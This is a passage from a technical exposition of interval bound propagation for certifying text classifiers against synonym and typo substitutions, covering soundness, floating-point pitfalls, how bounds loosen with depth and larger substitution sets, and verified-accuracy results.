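The induction starts at the inputs. The box at position i contains the vector of every word in S_i, so whichever word the attacker picks, each coordinate of its vector is in the corresponding interval.

Suppose the claim holds for all the nodes that a later node depends on. Then, for any text in the perturbation space, every input of the later node lies in its interval. The node's rule returns an interval that contains the output for every combination of inputs from those intervals, including the combination that this text produces, so the node's value lies in its interval too. Applying this argument to each node in list order proves the claim for all nodes.

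The margin is the last node. If its interval lies entirely above zero, every text in the perturbation space has a positive margin, so the classifier labels them all correctly.

The only condition on each rule is that its output interval covers everything the operation can produce from its input intervals. Mirman and colleagues prove soundness in the same modular way, by showing that chaining two sound rules gives a sound rule. A network with a new kind of operation therefore needs only a rule for that operation, not a new proof for the whole network. Replacing a rule with a tighter one is also safe if the new rule meets the same condition.

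### What can void the certificate

The proof rests on several assumptions, and a real system can violate any of them.

The most obvious assumption is that the attacker uses only words from the sets, but the certificate may not cover the original text even when every swap was permitted. A deployed classifier may receive a text that an attacker has already altered, and it can certify that text using the neighbours of the words in it. Nearest-neighbour lists are not symmetric, however. For example, "finest" may be among the eight nearest neighbours of "best" without the reverse being true. If the attacker replaced "best" with "finest", the certificate then does not guarantee that the original would have received the same answer.

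The proof also does not cover deletions that a misspelling triggers during preprocessing. Jia and colleagues delete words outside their vocabulary, so the system drops any word that a misspelling pushes out of it.

More generally, the certifier and the running system have to perform the same computation. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) list ordinary errors that break this match, including different conventions for padding short texts, wrong attention masks, and networks left in training mode. A certificate for the wrong padding convention, they write, "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation." Their system runs and bounds the network using a single computation graph, and it uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to check certificates from outside tools. Its proofs do not cover the fast routines for graphics processors.

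Many current language models use a tokeniser to split words into pieces, and synonyms may have different numbers of pieces. If "best" is one piece and "finest" is two, replacing "best" with "finest" lengthens the text by one position and shifts every later word. The proof then no longer applies, because it assumes one vector per position and a fixed number of positions. The character-level classifiers of Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because each typing error replaces one character with another. A word-level model could avoid it by merging each word's pieces into one vector before drawing the box, since the merged vector depends only on that word.

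Embeddings that depend on context cause a similar failure. In the 2019 models, "film" has the same vector in every sentence. In a model such as BERT, the vector for "film" changes when "best" next to it becomes "finest", even if the attacker is not allowed to change "film". A box built from each word's own vectors then misses some of the values the network can reach. Huang and colleagues say they do not consider such embeddings. One can still draw the boxes at the model's first layer, before any context enters, and carry intervals through all later layers. This is sound but adds many layers through which the intervals can widen.

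### Rounding

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding matters both in the network's own run and in the certifier's calculation.

The published cases of rounding breaking certificates concern image classifiers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (a different Jia from the Stanford paper's), attacked MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be complete. They darkened a test image until the verifier only just certified it, found a nearby image where the margin was almost zero, and added tiny random noise until rounding changed the answer. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets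 on five implementations of the same layers, and 82 of the 320 cases produced an image that contradicted the verifier. The largest margin that the noise overturned was 0.00032.

The attack was less effective against looser methods. CROWN, which bounds a network with linear functions instead of constants, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the decision boundary. Interval bounds are usually looser still, so the same attack should rarely find a certified text that close to the boundary. An attacker who swaps words also cannot add fine noise to the embeddings. But loose bounds can still produce false certificates, as Jia and Rinard showed with CROWN when they chose the network's weights themselves.

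Murray tested this protection on a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and multiplies the size of the input change by a limit on how fast the margin can change. On three ordinarily trained networks, a search found no certified test image that rounding could break at the standard size of change. Murray then tampered with the weights so that they add a million or more to every number in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps nearly cancel, so the certificates hardly change. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding such large numbers rounds away digits of the small ones, and the search broke 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three networks. The tampered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The trick would also work against interval bounds computed in exact arithmetic, because adding a constant moves both limits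 of an interval by the same amount and leaves the width unchanged.

The traditional remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses this kind of interval arithmetic to calculate certificates. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that outward rounding always encloses the exact result. It is also guaranteed to enclose the result the computer actually produces if the certifier adds the numbers in the same order as the network, but not if that order is unknown.

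For example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so adding 1 to that number and then subtracting the number gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A certifier that uses the second order gets the interval [1, 1], because no rounding occurs, but a network that uses the first order outputs 0, which is outside that interval. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of texts processed together, and it may vary between runs.

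Hwang and colleagues define interval analysis on floating-point numbers. Their rules round each limit to the nearest number, exactly as the network does, and the resulting intervals contain every output of the floating-point network. This works because rounding is monotone, meaning that a larger number never rounds to less than a smaller one does. Their intervals may not contain the exact result. Outward rounding covers the exact result, but it covers the floating-point result only if the operations are done in the same order as in the network. Both approaches compute the limits operation by operation. The fast centre-and-radius rule does its sums differently from the network, so in ordinary rounded arithmetic its intervals are not automatically guaranteed to contain either result. The stable softmax of Jia and colleagues prevents overflow and lost digits, but it does not control the direction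 of rounding.

Murray's tampered networks show that no fixed threshold is safe for every set of weights, although a lower limit of, say, 0.001 instead of 0 would have stopped every attack on MIPVerify above. Murray instead calculates how far rounding can move the outputs of the particular network and requires the margin to exceed that as well. The extra requirement eliminated few certificates on most of the networks tested.

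### The cost of a certificate

The interval calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes (ordinary runs of the network on one text), one for the centres and one for the radii. Drawing the boxes at the start adds little work, since it means reading at most nine vectors per position. In the version of Huang and colleagues, the first layer has to process one altered sentence for every allowed single swap. LSTMs and attention models need more arithmetic, with four multiplications where an ordinary run needs one. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of possible texts, so a review with 10^271 versions takes no longer than a review of the same length with 10^31.

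Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, or 5 milliseconds each. The genetic attack took over 2,000 times as long. It ran for 40 rounds with 60 altered copies in each, so a review that withstood it required at least 2,400 runs of the network.

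## Why the bounds loosen with depth

The interval rules keep a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network and discard everything else, including how the numbers depend on one another. In the small network above, they could not certify a robust text because d1 fed two neurons and the interval calculation allowed it a different value in each. A deeper network has many more numbers that share inputs, and each layer widens intervals that are already too wide.

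### The dependency problem

In the simplest case, the network multiplies a single variable x by itself, where x lies in [−1, 2]. The product rule takes the four products of end points, 1, −2, −2 and 4, and returns [−2, 4]. The true range is [0, 4], since a square cannot be negative. The −2 comes from setting x to −1 in one factor and 2 in the other.

Interval subtraction can also give bounds that are too wide. For x in [0, 1], it gives [−1, 1] for x − x, although the result is always 0. This overestimate, which arises when a variable appears more than once in a calculation, is called the dependency problem. Both *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) and *InTAct* (2025) illustrate it with this example.

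The size of the overestimate depends on how one writes the calculation. For x in [−1, 1], the expression x² + x has the true range [−0.25, 2], but adding the ranges of x² and x gives [−1, 2]. Rewriting the expression as (x + 0.5)² − 0.25 leaves only one x, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. Gowal and colleagues use the same kind of rewriting when they merge the subtraction of class scores into the last layer.

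Interval arithmetic returns the exact range of a continuous expression when every variable appears only once. The bounds on each individual output of a single affine layer are therefore exact, since each input enters each output once. With a second layer, an input reaches the output through every hidden neuron it feeds. If it feeds 100 hidden neurons, interval arithmetic treats it as if it were 100 separate variables.

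### How the excess compounds

A layer with weights W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] maps (x, y) to (x + y, x − y). If both inputs lie in [−1, 1], the possible inputs fill a square, which the layer turns into a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Each output ranges over [−2, 2], so the interval rule is exact for each one separately. But together the two intervals describe a square that contains the diamond and has twice its area. No input produces the corner (2, 2), for example, because x + y = 2 and x − y = 2 would require x = 2.

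Applying the same layer again gives (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x and (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which both lie in [−2, 2]. The interval rule starts from the full square, including (2, 2), and returns [−4, 4] for each. This loss is called the wrapping effect because each layer wraps the reachable set in a box and passes the whole box on. In a linear network, it has the same cause as the dependency problem. The diamond is tilted because both of the first layer's outputs use the same x and y.

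The general formula follows from the radius rule. A linear layer with weights W turns input radii r into |W| r, and constants move only the centre. If a network consists of linear layers W_1 to W_L with no activations between them, one can multiply the matrices first and treat the whole network as a single layer. This gives the true radius, while working layer by layer gives a different one:

true radius = |W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1| r

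computed radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W_2| |W_1| r

The true and computed radii differ only in whether the absolute value comes after or before the sum over hidden neurons. With two layers, the true radius contains, for input j and output i, the number |Σ_k (W_2)_ik (W_1)_kj|, while the computed radius contains Σ_k |(W_2)_ik (W_1)_kj|. The product (W_2)_ik (W_1)_kj is the effect of the input on the output along the path through hidden neuron k. Paths that raise the output can cancel paths that lower it in the true radius, but the computed radius adds the magnitudes of all the effects.

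Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove both formulas for any number of layers, and they have since checked all their proofs in Lean. For the matrix W above, with both inputs starting at radius 1, the formulas give these values:

| Layers | True radius | Computed radius | Computed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
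| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |

The true radius doubles every two layers, because applying W twice doubles each input, but the computed radius doubles at every layer. If the margin were one of the outputs after ten layers, a margin above 32 at the centre of the box would be enough for robustness, but certifying it would require a margin above 1,024. Making the input box 32 times smaller would lower that requirement to 32. This is possible for images, where one can certify smaller pixel changes, but not for synonyms, because the embedding fixes their distances from the original word.

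Smaller weights do not help either. Dividing W by √2 gives a matrix that preserves lengths, so after ten layers the true radius is back at 1, but the computed radius is 32. Such matrices, called orthogonal, are a natural choice for the starting weights of a deep network. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) analyzes random orthogonal layers in n dimensions. One layer multiplies the radius by about √(2n/π). Several orthogonal layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the true radius stays near its value after one layer, while the computed radius grows by the same factor at every layer. For n = 300 the factor is about 14, and after five layers the bounds are about 36,000 times too wide.

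Trained networks show the same effect. Krukowski and colleagues ran 1,000 random points from each input box through image classifiers and recorded the range of the outputs. They compared this range with the interval bounds and with the bounds from affine arithmetic, which stores each number as a linear function of the inputs plus an error term. On medium and large networks for handwritten digits, the affine bounds stayed close to the sampled range. The interval bounds were useless even for moderate pixel changes, because they allowed class probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. Random points miss the extremes, so the true range is somewhat wider than the sampled one and even closer to the affine bounds. The networks' outputs therefore varied little, and most of the width of the interval bounds came from interval arithmetic.

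### Propagation tightness

Mao and colleagues measure the loss with propagation tightness, which is the width of the best possible output box divided by the width of the box that interval propagation computes. A tightness of 1 means no loss, and the ten-layer example has a tightness of 1/32, or about 0.03.

They also show that a network of two linear layers has a tightness of 1 exactly when, for every input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign, with zeros allowed. Layers without negative weights meet this condition, and so do some layers with negative weights. Two copies of W do not, because the paths from y to the first output have the values 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × (−1) = −1. These cancel in the network, but the interval calculation adds their absolute values and gets 2.

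This condition is severe when no weight is zero. If two inputs push one output in the same direction, they must also agree in direction on every other output, so two such layers could never compute both x + y and x − y without loss. The signs in one row and one column of the combined matrix determine all the rest. With 300 inputs and 300 outputs, 599 signs are free and the other 89,401 are fixed. Zero weights relax the condition. For example, a layer that copies its inputs loses nothing, whichever linear layer follows it.

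Networks start training with random weights, which are far from meeting the condition. For two linear layers with n hidden neurons between them and independent, normally distributed weights, the tightness is approximately √(π/(2n)), because n terms with random signs largely cancel and typically have a sum of order √n, while their absolute values have a sum of order n. With 500 hidden neurons the tightness is about 0.056, so the bounds are about 18 times too wide. The number of inputs and the scale of the weights don't affect this figure. Some training recipes choose starting weights that keep the intervals equally wide from layer to layer, but this shrinks the true ranges along with the computed ones, so the tightness stays the same.

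Depth loosens the bounds more than width does. Mao and colleagues group the layers into pairs, each of which loosens the bounds further, so the tightness of L layers is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. A network of six layers with 500 neurons each has a tightness below 0.0002 at initialization, so its bounds are more than 5,000 times too wide. Tightness thus falls polynomially with width (four times as many neurons halve it) and exponentially with depth.

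ReLU activations reduce this loosening slightly. With random weights, a given input switches off about half the hidden neurons, which removes the paths through them and the looseness those paths would add. For wide two-layer networks, this raises the tightness by a factor of √2, or about 1.414. In simulations, Mao and colleagues found factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

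Tightness in a ReLU network varies from input to input, so it is estimated using boxes so small that no neuron switches on or off inside them. On a three-layer digit classifier, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value for pixel changes up to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and within 2.2% at 0.1. A box around nine synonyms is probably much larger relative to the network's switching points, so the estimate may be less accurate for text.

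### Deeper and wider image networks

The best measurements of how depth and width affect trained networks come from image classifiers. Mao and colleagues used interval bounds to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on the CIFAR-10 image dataset to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of each pixel's range. The share of training images that interval bounds could certify rose up to seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks have more capacity and should fit their training images better.

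Tightness dropped quickly as depth increased to seven layers, then rose. Mao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that, in the deeper networks, training had to keep the bounds tight rather than fit the data more closely. Training against the bounds raises tightness far above its starting value, but the restrictions on the weights reduce accuracy.

Widening networks did less harm than deepening them. As the seven-layer network grew from half to 16 times the standard width, the certified share of training images kept rising, by smaller and smaller amounts, and tightness declined only gradually. On test images, which were certified with a much stronger verifier, doubling the width raised certified accuracy only from 55.9% to 56.2% for changes of 2/255. For changes of 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 34.2% to 34.0%, although the paper describes an improvement in all settings. The clearest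 gain came from small fully connected networks for handwritten digits, with six hidden layers. Going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised their certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%, while tightness fell from 0.87 to 0.80.

Width helps trained networks, even though random wide layers are looser than random narrow ones. One explanation is that a narrow layer forces the network to compress its input. Suppose a network compresses its input into k numbers along random directions and then reconstructs the input from them. If the data has only k underlying dimensions, the network can reconstruct every data point exactly. But the box around a point has width in every coordinate, and compression mixes these widths. Mao and colleagues show that for inputs with very many coordinates, the best possible output box is about 0.8√k times as wide as the input box, and the computed one about 0.64k times.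 For k = 100, these factors are 8 and 64. A layer as wide as its input can avoid both kinds of widening by copying the input. Trained networks can use such arrangements, but random ones do not.

### Bag-of-words models and CNNs

None of these measurements used text, but the algebra applies to any network. In the bag-of-words model of Jia and colleagues, the averaging step does not loosen the bounds. The loosening begins with the two affine layers that follow, which have 100 hidden neurons and a ReLU between them. According to the formula for random weights, the bounds of those two layers are five or six times too wide before training, which training can plausibly correct.

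A convolutional network loosens the bounds further because its windows overlap. The same word enters several windows, and the model then averages the results. The interval for each window covers that word's whole box, and averaging treats these intervals as if each window could contain a different synonym, so any cancellation between windows is lost. For example, the lower limit may combine a value for "best" in one window with a value for "finest" in the next, at the same position in the text.

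### A layer for every word

An LSTM applies the same step 200 times in a row to read a 200-word review. Jia and colleagues suspect that looseness builds up over these steps, and they certified fewer film reviews with their LSTM than with their CNN.

Its gates also multiply numbers that depend on one another, as in the x times x example. The input gate and the candidate value are computed from the same inputs. Suppose, to simplify, that both depend on one number x in [−2, 2], and that the gate is sigmoid(x) and the candidate is tanh(x), which always lies between −1 and 1. The gate then lies in [0.12, 0.88] and the candidate in [−0.96, 0.96], so the interval for their product is [−0.85, 0.85]. But the gate is nearly closed whenever the candidate is strongly negative, so the product never falls below −0.21. The computed lower limit is about four times the true minimum after one multiplication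 in one step.

The squeezing functions also limit the loosening, because they keep a gate's interval within [0, 1] and a candidate's within [−1, 1], however wide the incoming intervals are. The largest absolute value that the running state's interval allows can therefore grow by at most 1 per word, whereas in a linear network the excess can multiply at every layer. But if a forget gate's interval is [0, 1], the network could either keep its state or erase it, so a state of exactly 5 can become the interval [−1, 6] in one step. If that happens at many words, the final interval contains almost no information about the text.

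So an LSTM is certifiable only if its gates stay within narrow ranges whatever the attacker does, and Jia and colleagues tested whether training can achieve that. In their synthetic task, the input is a sequence of 3 to 10 random words and the answer is yes if the first word equals the last. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. A bag-of-words model cannot solve this task. An LSTM has to remember the first word until it reaches the last, whatever words the attacker puts in between.

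After training on 4,000 sequences, an LSTM with a 300-dimensional state reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the first word sets one entry of the state to 1, and for every possible middle word the forget gate stays in [0.99, 1] and the input gate in [0, 0.01]. A ten-word sequence has at most eight middle words, after which the interval for that entry is [0.85, 1.08]. If the first word instead sets the entry to −1, the interval is [−1.08, −0.85], so the two cases remain easy to tell apart.

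The LSTM needed 50 training passes through the data with the ordinary loss, then 50 more while the boxes grew to full size and the worst-case term gained weight, and then 17 at the final settings. Without the first 50 passes, it got stuck in a poor solution. A smaller LSTM also failed.

The result shows that length alone does not make the method fail, at least up to ten steps. Film reviews are harder because they are many times longer and the words an attacker can replace often carry the sentiment. In the artificial task, the network could keep its gates almost shut for all replaceable words, because none of them mattered. A network classifying a review must let "best" and its synonyms change its state, and every such change adds a new interval.

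### Attention weights that no longer sum to 1

The earlier attention example showed that intervals lose the constraint that softmax weights sum to 1. If three scores each lie in [0, 1], each weight has an upper limit of e/(e + 2), or 0.576, and a lower limit of 1/(1 + 2e), or 0.155. Any weighted sum computed from these limits therefore allows the weights to total anywhere from 0.47 to 1.73.

Longer texts and wider score intervals make this worse. With n scores that each lie in [0, w], the upper limits on the softmax weights add up to n·e^w/(e^w + n − 1). As n grows, this total approaches e^w, which is about 2.72 for w = 1 and 20 for w = 3. In a long text, moderate uncertainty in the scores is enough to make the bounds on the weighted average too loose to be useful.

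Other verification work tries to repair the missing constraint. *STR-Cert* (2024), on networks that read text in images, notes that earlier bounds handled each softmax output separately and so ignored the sum. It drops the limits on one output and defines that output as 1 minus the others, which restores the sum exactly. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) instead represents all the softmax outputs with the same underlying variables, so the difference between two outputs reflects that one tends to fall when the other rises. With the three scores above, separate intervals allow the first weight to exceed the second by up to 0.42, but the largest possible difference is 0.36.

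Attention also combines positions, but the attention model of Jia and colleagues has only one attention step. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, stack many layers of self-attention, in which each word attends to all the words in the text. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies two features of these layers that make verification hard. The layers multiply and divide numbers that both vary, and every position depends on all the others. A single replaced word therefore puts intervals at every position after one layer, whereas an LSTM passes them on only from one word to the next.

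The product x times x can also appear in self-attention. A word's attention score with itself is the dot product of two lists that the network computes from the same vector. If the same entry of both lists equals x, and x lies in [−1, 2], interval propagation bounds that entry's contribution to the score by [−2, 4], although the true range is [0, 4], and the softmax then exponentiates the looser bounds.

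Transformers also add each layer's input to its output. If a layer computes −0.5x, the sum is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, but interval propagation bounds the two terms separately and gives a radius 1.5 times that of x, which is three times the true radius. Dozens of layers repeat this step. Shi and colleagues used linear bounds, which keep part of the dependence on the input and were much tighter than intervals.

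The 2019 experiments give little direct evidence about deep text models. Huang and colleagues used a shallow convolutional network with a few fully connected layers. They list limited depth as a weakness of their work and expect interval bounds to loosen as layers are added. They left recurrent networks and self-attention to future work. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, also describes interval arithmetic as too coarse for deep networks, and reports that recent work usually combines it with linear approximations. Jia and colleagues tried making their CNN for film reviews deeper or wider, but it still fit even its training reviews poorly.

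## Why the bounds loosen with larger substitution sets

The network's layers multiply the width of the input intervals, which depends on the substitutions the attacker may make. A longer list of synonyms for a word widens the box at that word's position, and a text with more replaceable words has more boxes with nonzero width. Both make the text harder to certify, partly because the attacker is stronger and partly because the boxes contain more combinations of values that no text can produce.

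### A fourth synonym

Suppose the set of good, fine and great gains a fourth word, "decent", at (0.9, −0.4).

| | good, fine, great | with decent |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for d1 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| Interval for d2 | [0.4, 1.2] | [−0.4, 1.2] |
| Real range of d1 + d2 | [1.0, 2.6] | [0.5, 2.6] |
| Range of d1 + d2 over the box | [1.0, 2.6] | [0.2, 2.6] |

Adding "decent" leaves the interval for d1 unchanged, because the word's first coordinate lies between the old limits, but it lowers the minimum of d2 from 0.4 to −0.4. The true minimum of the sum d1 + d2 falls to 0.5, the value at "decent". The minimum over the box falls further, to 0.2, at the corner (0.6, −0.4), which combines d1 from "fine" with d2 from "decent". The box therefore no longer gives the exact range of the sum, as it did for the three original words.

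Looser bounds can cause a text to lose its certificate. Suppose a classifier's score is d1 + d2 − 0.3 and the review is positive. The lowest score over the first three words is 0.7, and the box gives the same value. Adding "decent" to the set lowers the true minimum to 0.2, so the classifier is still correct for every word, but the box gives −0.1. In the small network used earlier, where the score was ReLU(d1 + d2) − ReLU(d1), "decent" scores 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the classifier gets the review wrong and no sound method could certify it.

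Adding a word to a substitution set can never tighten the bounds of a given network. Each interval rule returns an interval at least as wide when its inputs widen, so the computed minimum margin either falls or stays the same. It stays the same if the new word lies inside the existing box, as "nice" would at (0.8, 0.5). The looseness of the bounds therefore depends on how far the words spread, and two distant words make a wider box than fifty close together.

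### How fast the box widens

The earlier model of random words, in which each coordinate follows a normal distribution, shows what to expect from longer lists. The average distance between the smallest and the largest value in one coordinate is:

- 1.13 standard deviations for 2 words,
- 2.97 for 9 words,
- 3.93 for 25 words.

Going from two words to nine multiplies the interval width by 2.6, but going from nine to 25 adds only about a third. Each added word tends to widen the interval less as the set grows, because it widens a coordinate's interval only if its value there is the new smallest or largest. The last of n random draws is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 2/n chance of being the smallest or largest. A ninth word would widen the interval in about 67 of 300 coordinates, and a 25th word in about 24.

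A ninth word can widen the box in any coordinate. In a single coordinate, it stays within the existing limits if it takes one of the seven middle ranks out of nine, which has probability 7/9. The chance that it stays within the limits in all 300 independent coordinates is (7/9)^300, or about 1 in 10^33, so in practice every new word widens the box somewhere.

Real substitution lists probably widen the interval faster than random draws do, because they start with the nearest neighbours and move outward. A ninth or tenth neighbour is by construction a worse synonym than the first eight. It may also lie anywhere in the classifier's embedding, since Jia and colleagues chose the neighbours in a different one. Their limit of eight has become a convention, and Bouri and colleagues used it again in 2026 with a maximum distance of 0.5. Experiments have mostly varied the number of words an attacker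 may replace, not the length of the lists, so there is little direct evidence on the effect of longer lists.

Jia and colleagues say that interval bounds can handle spelling errors in principle, but that spelling errors yield more versions of each word than synonyms do. A five-letter word has 5 × 25 = 125 misspellings with exactly one wrong letter. In the random model, the word and these misspellings would span about 5.2 standard deviations per coordinate, compared with 2.97 for a full synonym list.

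### More replaceable words

The bounds also loosen when the attacker can change more positions. If a score is the sum of one contribution per word, the worst-case score is the sum of the worst contributions at every position, so each replaceable word lowers it further. Averaging reduces this effect. In a bag-of-words model, the interval for the average is as wide as the average of the words' intervals, so its width depends on the share of words that have synonyms, not on the length of the review.

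When the attacker may replace every word, that width is exact for each coordinate of the average, because some choice of substitutions reaches each end of the interval. An attacker who may replace only six words of a 200-word review can move the average roughly 6/200 as far as one who may replace them all, but the boxes don't encode this limit. If all 200 words have equally spread synonyms, the resulting interval is about 33 times too wide.

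Huang and colleagues counted how many texts a budget leaves. These are the largest numbers for any text in each test set, including the original:

| | delta = 1 | delta = 2 | delta = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Film-review sentences, typing errors | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| News articles, typing errors | 722 | 260,282 | not counted |

The counts in the typing-error rows depend on the length of the text, since each character has just one permitted replacement. A text with 205 replaceable characters gives the original, 205 texts with one error, and 205 × 204 / 2 = 20,910 with two, for a total of 21,116. The longest news article has 721 such characters, and allowing a third error would bring its count to about 62 million.

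A character-level text thus has smaller substitution sets than a word-level text, with two characters each, but at many more positions. For classifiers with ordinary training, the many positions did far more harm. Huang and colleagues found by exhaustive search that the word-level classifier got 69.8% of the film-review sentences right under every choice of up to three synonyms, while the character-level classifier got only 10.3% right under every choice of up to three typing errors. Exhaustive search doesn't use bounds, so this difference comes entirely from the classifiers' vulnerability.

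### A region that respects the budget

To build the budget into the region, Huang and colleagues replaced the separate boxes with one shape around the whole text. Write x0 for the list of numbers that represents the original text, and p_1 to p_M for the same list after each of the M possible single swaps. Their region is the convex hull of x0 and the M points

x0 + delta × (p_m − x0).

This shape is a simplex, the general name for a triangle, a tetrahedron and their counterparts in higher dimensions. Each corner other than x0 represents a single word swap, scaled to delta times the distance from the original word to its synonym. When delta = 1, the corners are the original text and the texts with one word swapped, so the region is exactly their convex hull.

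The region contains every text with up to delta swaps. A text with k swaps at different positions, where k is at most delta, equals x0 plus the sum of its k differences p_m − x0, because each difference is zero except at the position of its own swap. We give each of the k matching corners, x0 + delta(p_m − x0), the weight 1/delta and give x0 the remaining weight, 1 − k/delta. The factor delta in each corner cancels the 1/delta, so the weighted average is the text. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the text lies in the hull.

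Suppose a text has two words, each represented by one number. The original text is (0, 0), and each word has one synonym, which changes its number to 1. For delta = 1, the region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It excludes (1, 1), the text with both words replaced, which the box would include. For delta = 2, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle now includes (1, 1), as the proof requires, at the midpoint of its long side. But it also includes (2, 0), where the first word has moved twice as far as its only synonym, and its area is twice that of the box.

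The description stays small for any substitution budget delta. For typing errors, the longest film-review sentence needs 206 corners, although it has over 1.4 million possible versions at delta = 3.

### When the simplex is looser than the box

Stretching every swap by delta gives a loose bound when one swap is much worse than the others. Suppose a linear model gives a ten-word text a score of 0.5, which has to stay above zero. Each word has one synonym and contributes one number to the score, so the interval bound is exact at each position. One swap lowers the score by 0.15, and the other nine lower it by 0.05 each.

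| delta | True worst score | Simplex | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

At delta = 3, the strongest real attack makes the one swap that lowers the margin by 0.15 and two that lower it by 0.05 each, which leaves 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.25. The lowest point of the simplex is the corner that makes the 0.15 swap three times, at 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. The box always counts all ten swaps and gives 0.5 − 0.60 = −0.10. The simplex therefore certifies the text and the box does not. The two bounds are equal at delta = 4, and at delta = 5 the simplex is looser, at −0.25 against −0.10. No combination of seven swaps actually changes the prediction.

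For a linear score, the simplex bound subtracts delta times the largest drop from any single swap, and the box bound subtracts the sum of all the drops. The true worst case subtracts the sum of the delta largest drops. The simplex bound is therefore tighter as long as delta is smaller than the sum of all the drops divided by the largest drop, here 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. If each of the ten swaps lowered the score by 0.06, the simplex bound would be exact for every delta up to ten. Both regions contain every permitted text, so a verifier could also compute both bounds and keep the tighter one. Later work replaces both with an exact treatment of the substitution budget, at least where the bounds are linear.

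### How the network loses track of the budget

In a real network, the simplex covers only the first layer. Huang and colleagues' word-level classifier begins with 100 convolutional filters, each spanning five neighbouring words, followed by a ReLU, an average over the whole sentence and one linear layer.

At most five swaps can affect a filter that reads five words. If all five words change, the filter's output shifts by at most the sum of the largest shifts possible at each position, and that sum is at most five times the largest of them. From delta = 5, the simplex bound allows a shift at least that large. For the budgets of five and six, which Huang and colleagues also tested, ignoring the budget and adding up the worst swap at each of the five positions would therefore give a bound at least as tight on every first-layer output.

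The bounds loosen a second time right after the filters, when the method encloses their outputs in a box. The box has a separate interval for each window of words, and each interval allows for the worst swap in that window. A 20-word sentence has 16 windows of five words, and a single swap affects at most five of them. If one swap can lower a filter's output by at most 0.1, it can lower the average over all windows by at most 5 × 0.1 / 16, or about 0.03, but the intervals allow a drop of 0.1. The rest of the calculation therefore covers an attacker who can make all the allowed swaps separately in every window.

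The problem is worst when the first layer handles each word separately, with a window of one word. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) points this out for Transformers. Each word's interval then reaches delta times as far from the original value as it should, and all the words may still change at once, so the simplex is worse than the plain box for any budget above one. The simplex also requires an affine first layer. Xu and colleagues therefore dropped it and let every word change whenever they used intervals on LSTMs and Transformers.

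### Verified accuracy as the budget grows

Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers to withstand three changes and tested them with budgets from one to six. As the budget rose, accuracy fell under both attack and exhaustive search, and so did the share of examples that interval bounds could verify. At the largest budgets, the bounds still verified a sizable share for classifiers trained against them, but little for the others. On synonyms, accuracy under attack levelled off at larger budgets, while exhaustive search kept finding new errors. That search became infeasible at six synonyms and at four typing errors per sentence, so from those budgets on, nobody knows how much of the decline in the verified share comes from real errors rather than looser bounds.

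Xu and colleagues give exact figures for a one-layer Transformer on the same kind of film-review sentences, cut to at most 32 words. They build the substitution sets using Jia and colleagues' method. The table shows the percentage of test sentences verified for each budget, and the column for zero is ordinary accuracy.

| Training | Bounds used to verify | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
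| Ordinary | intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | linear | 82.0 | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Against interval bounds | intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Against linear bounds, one swap | linear | 79.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

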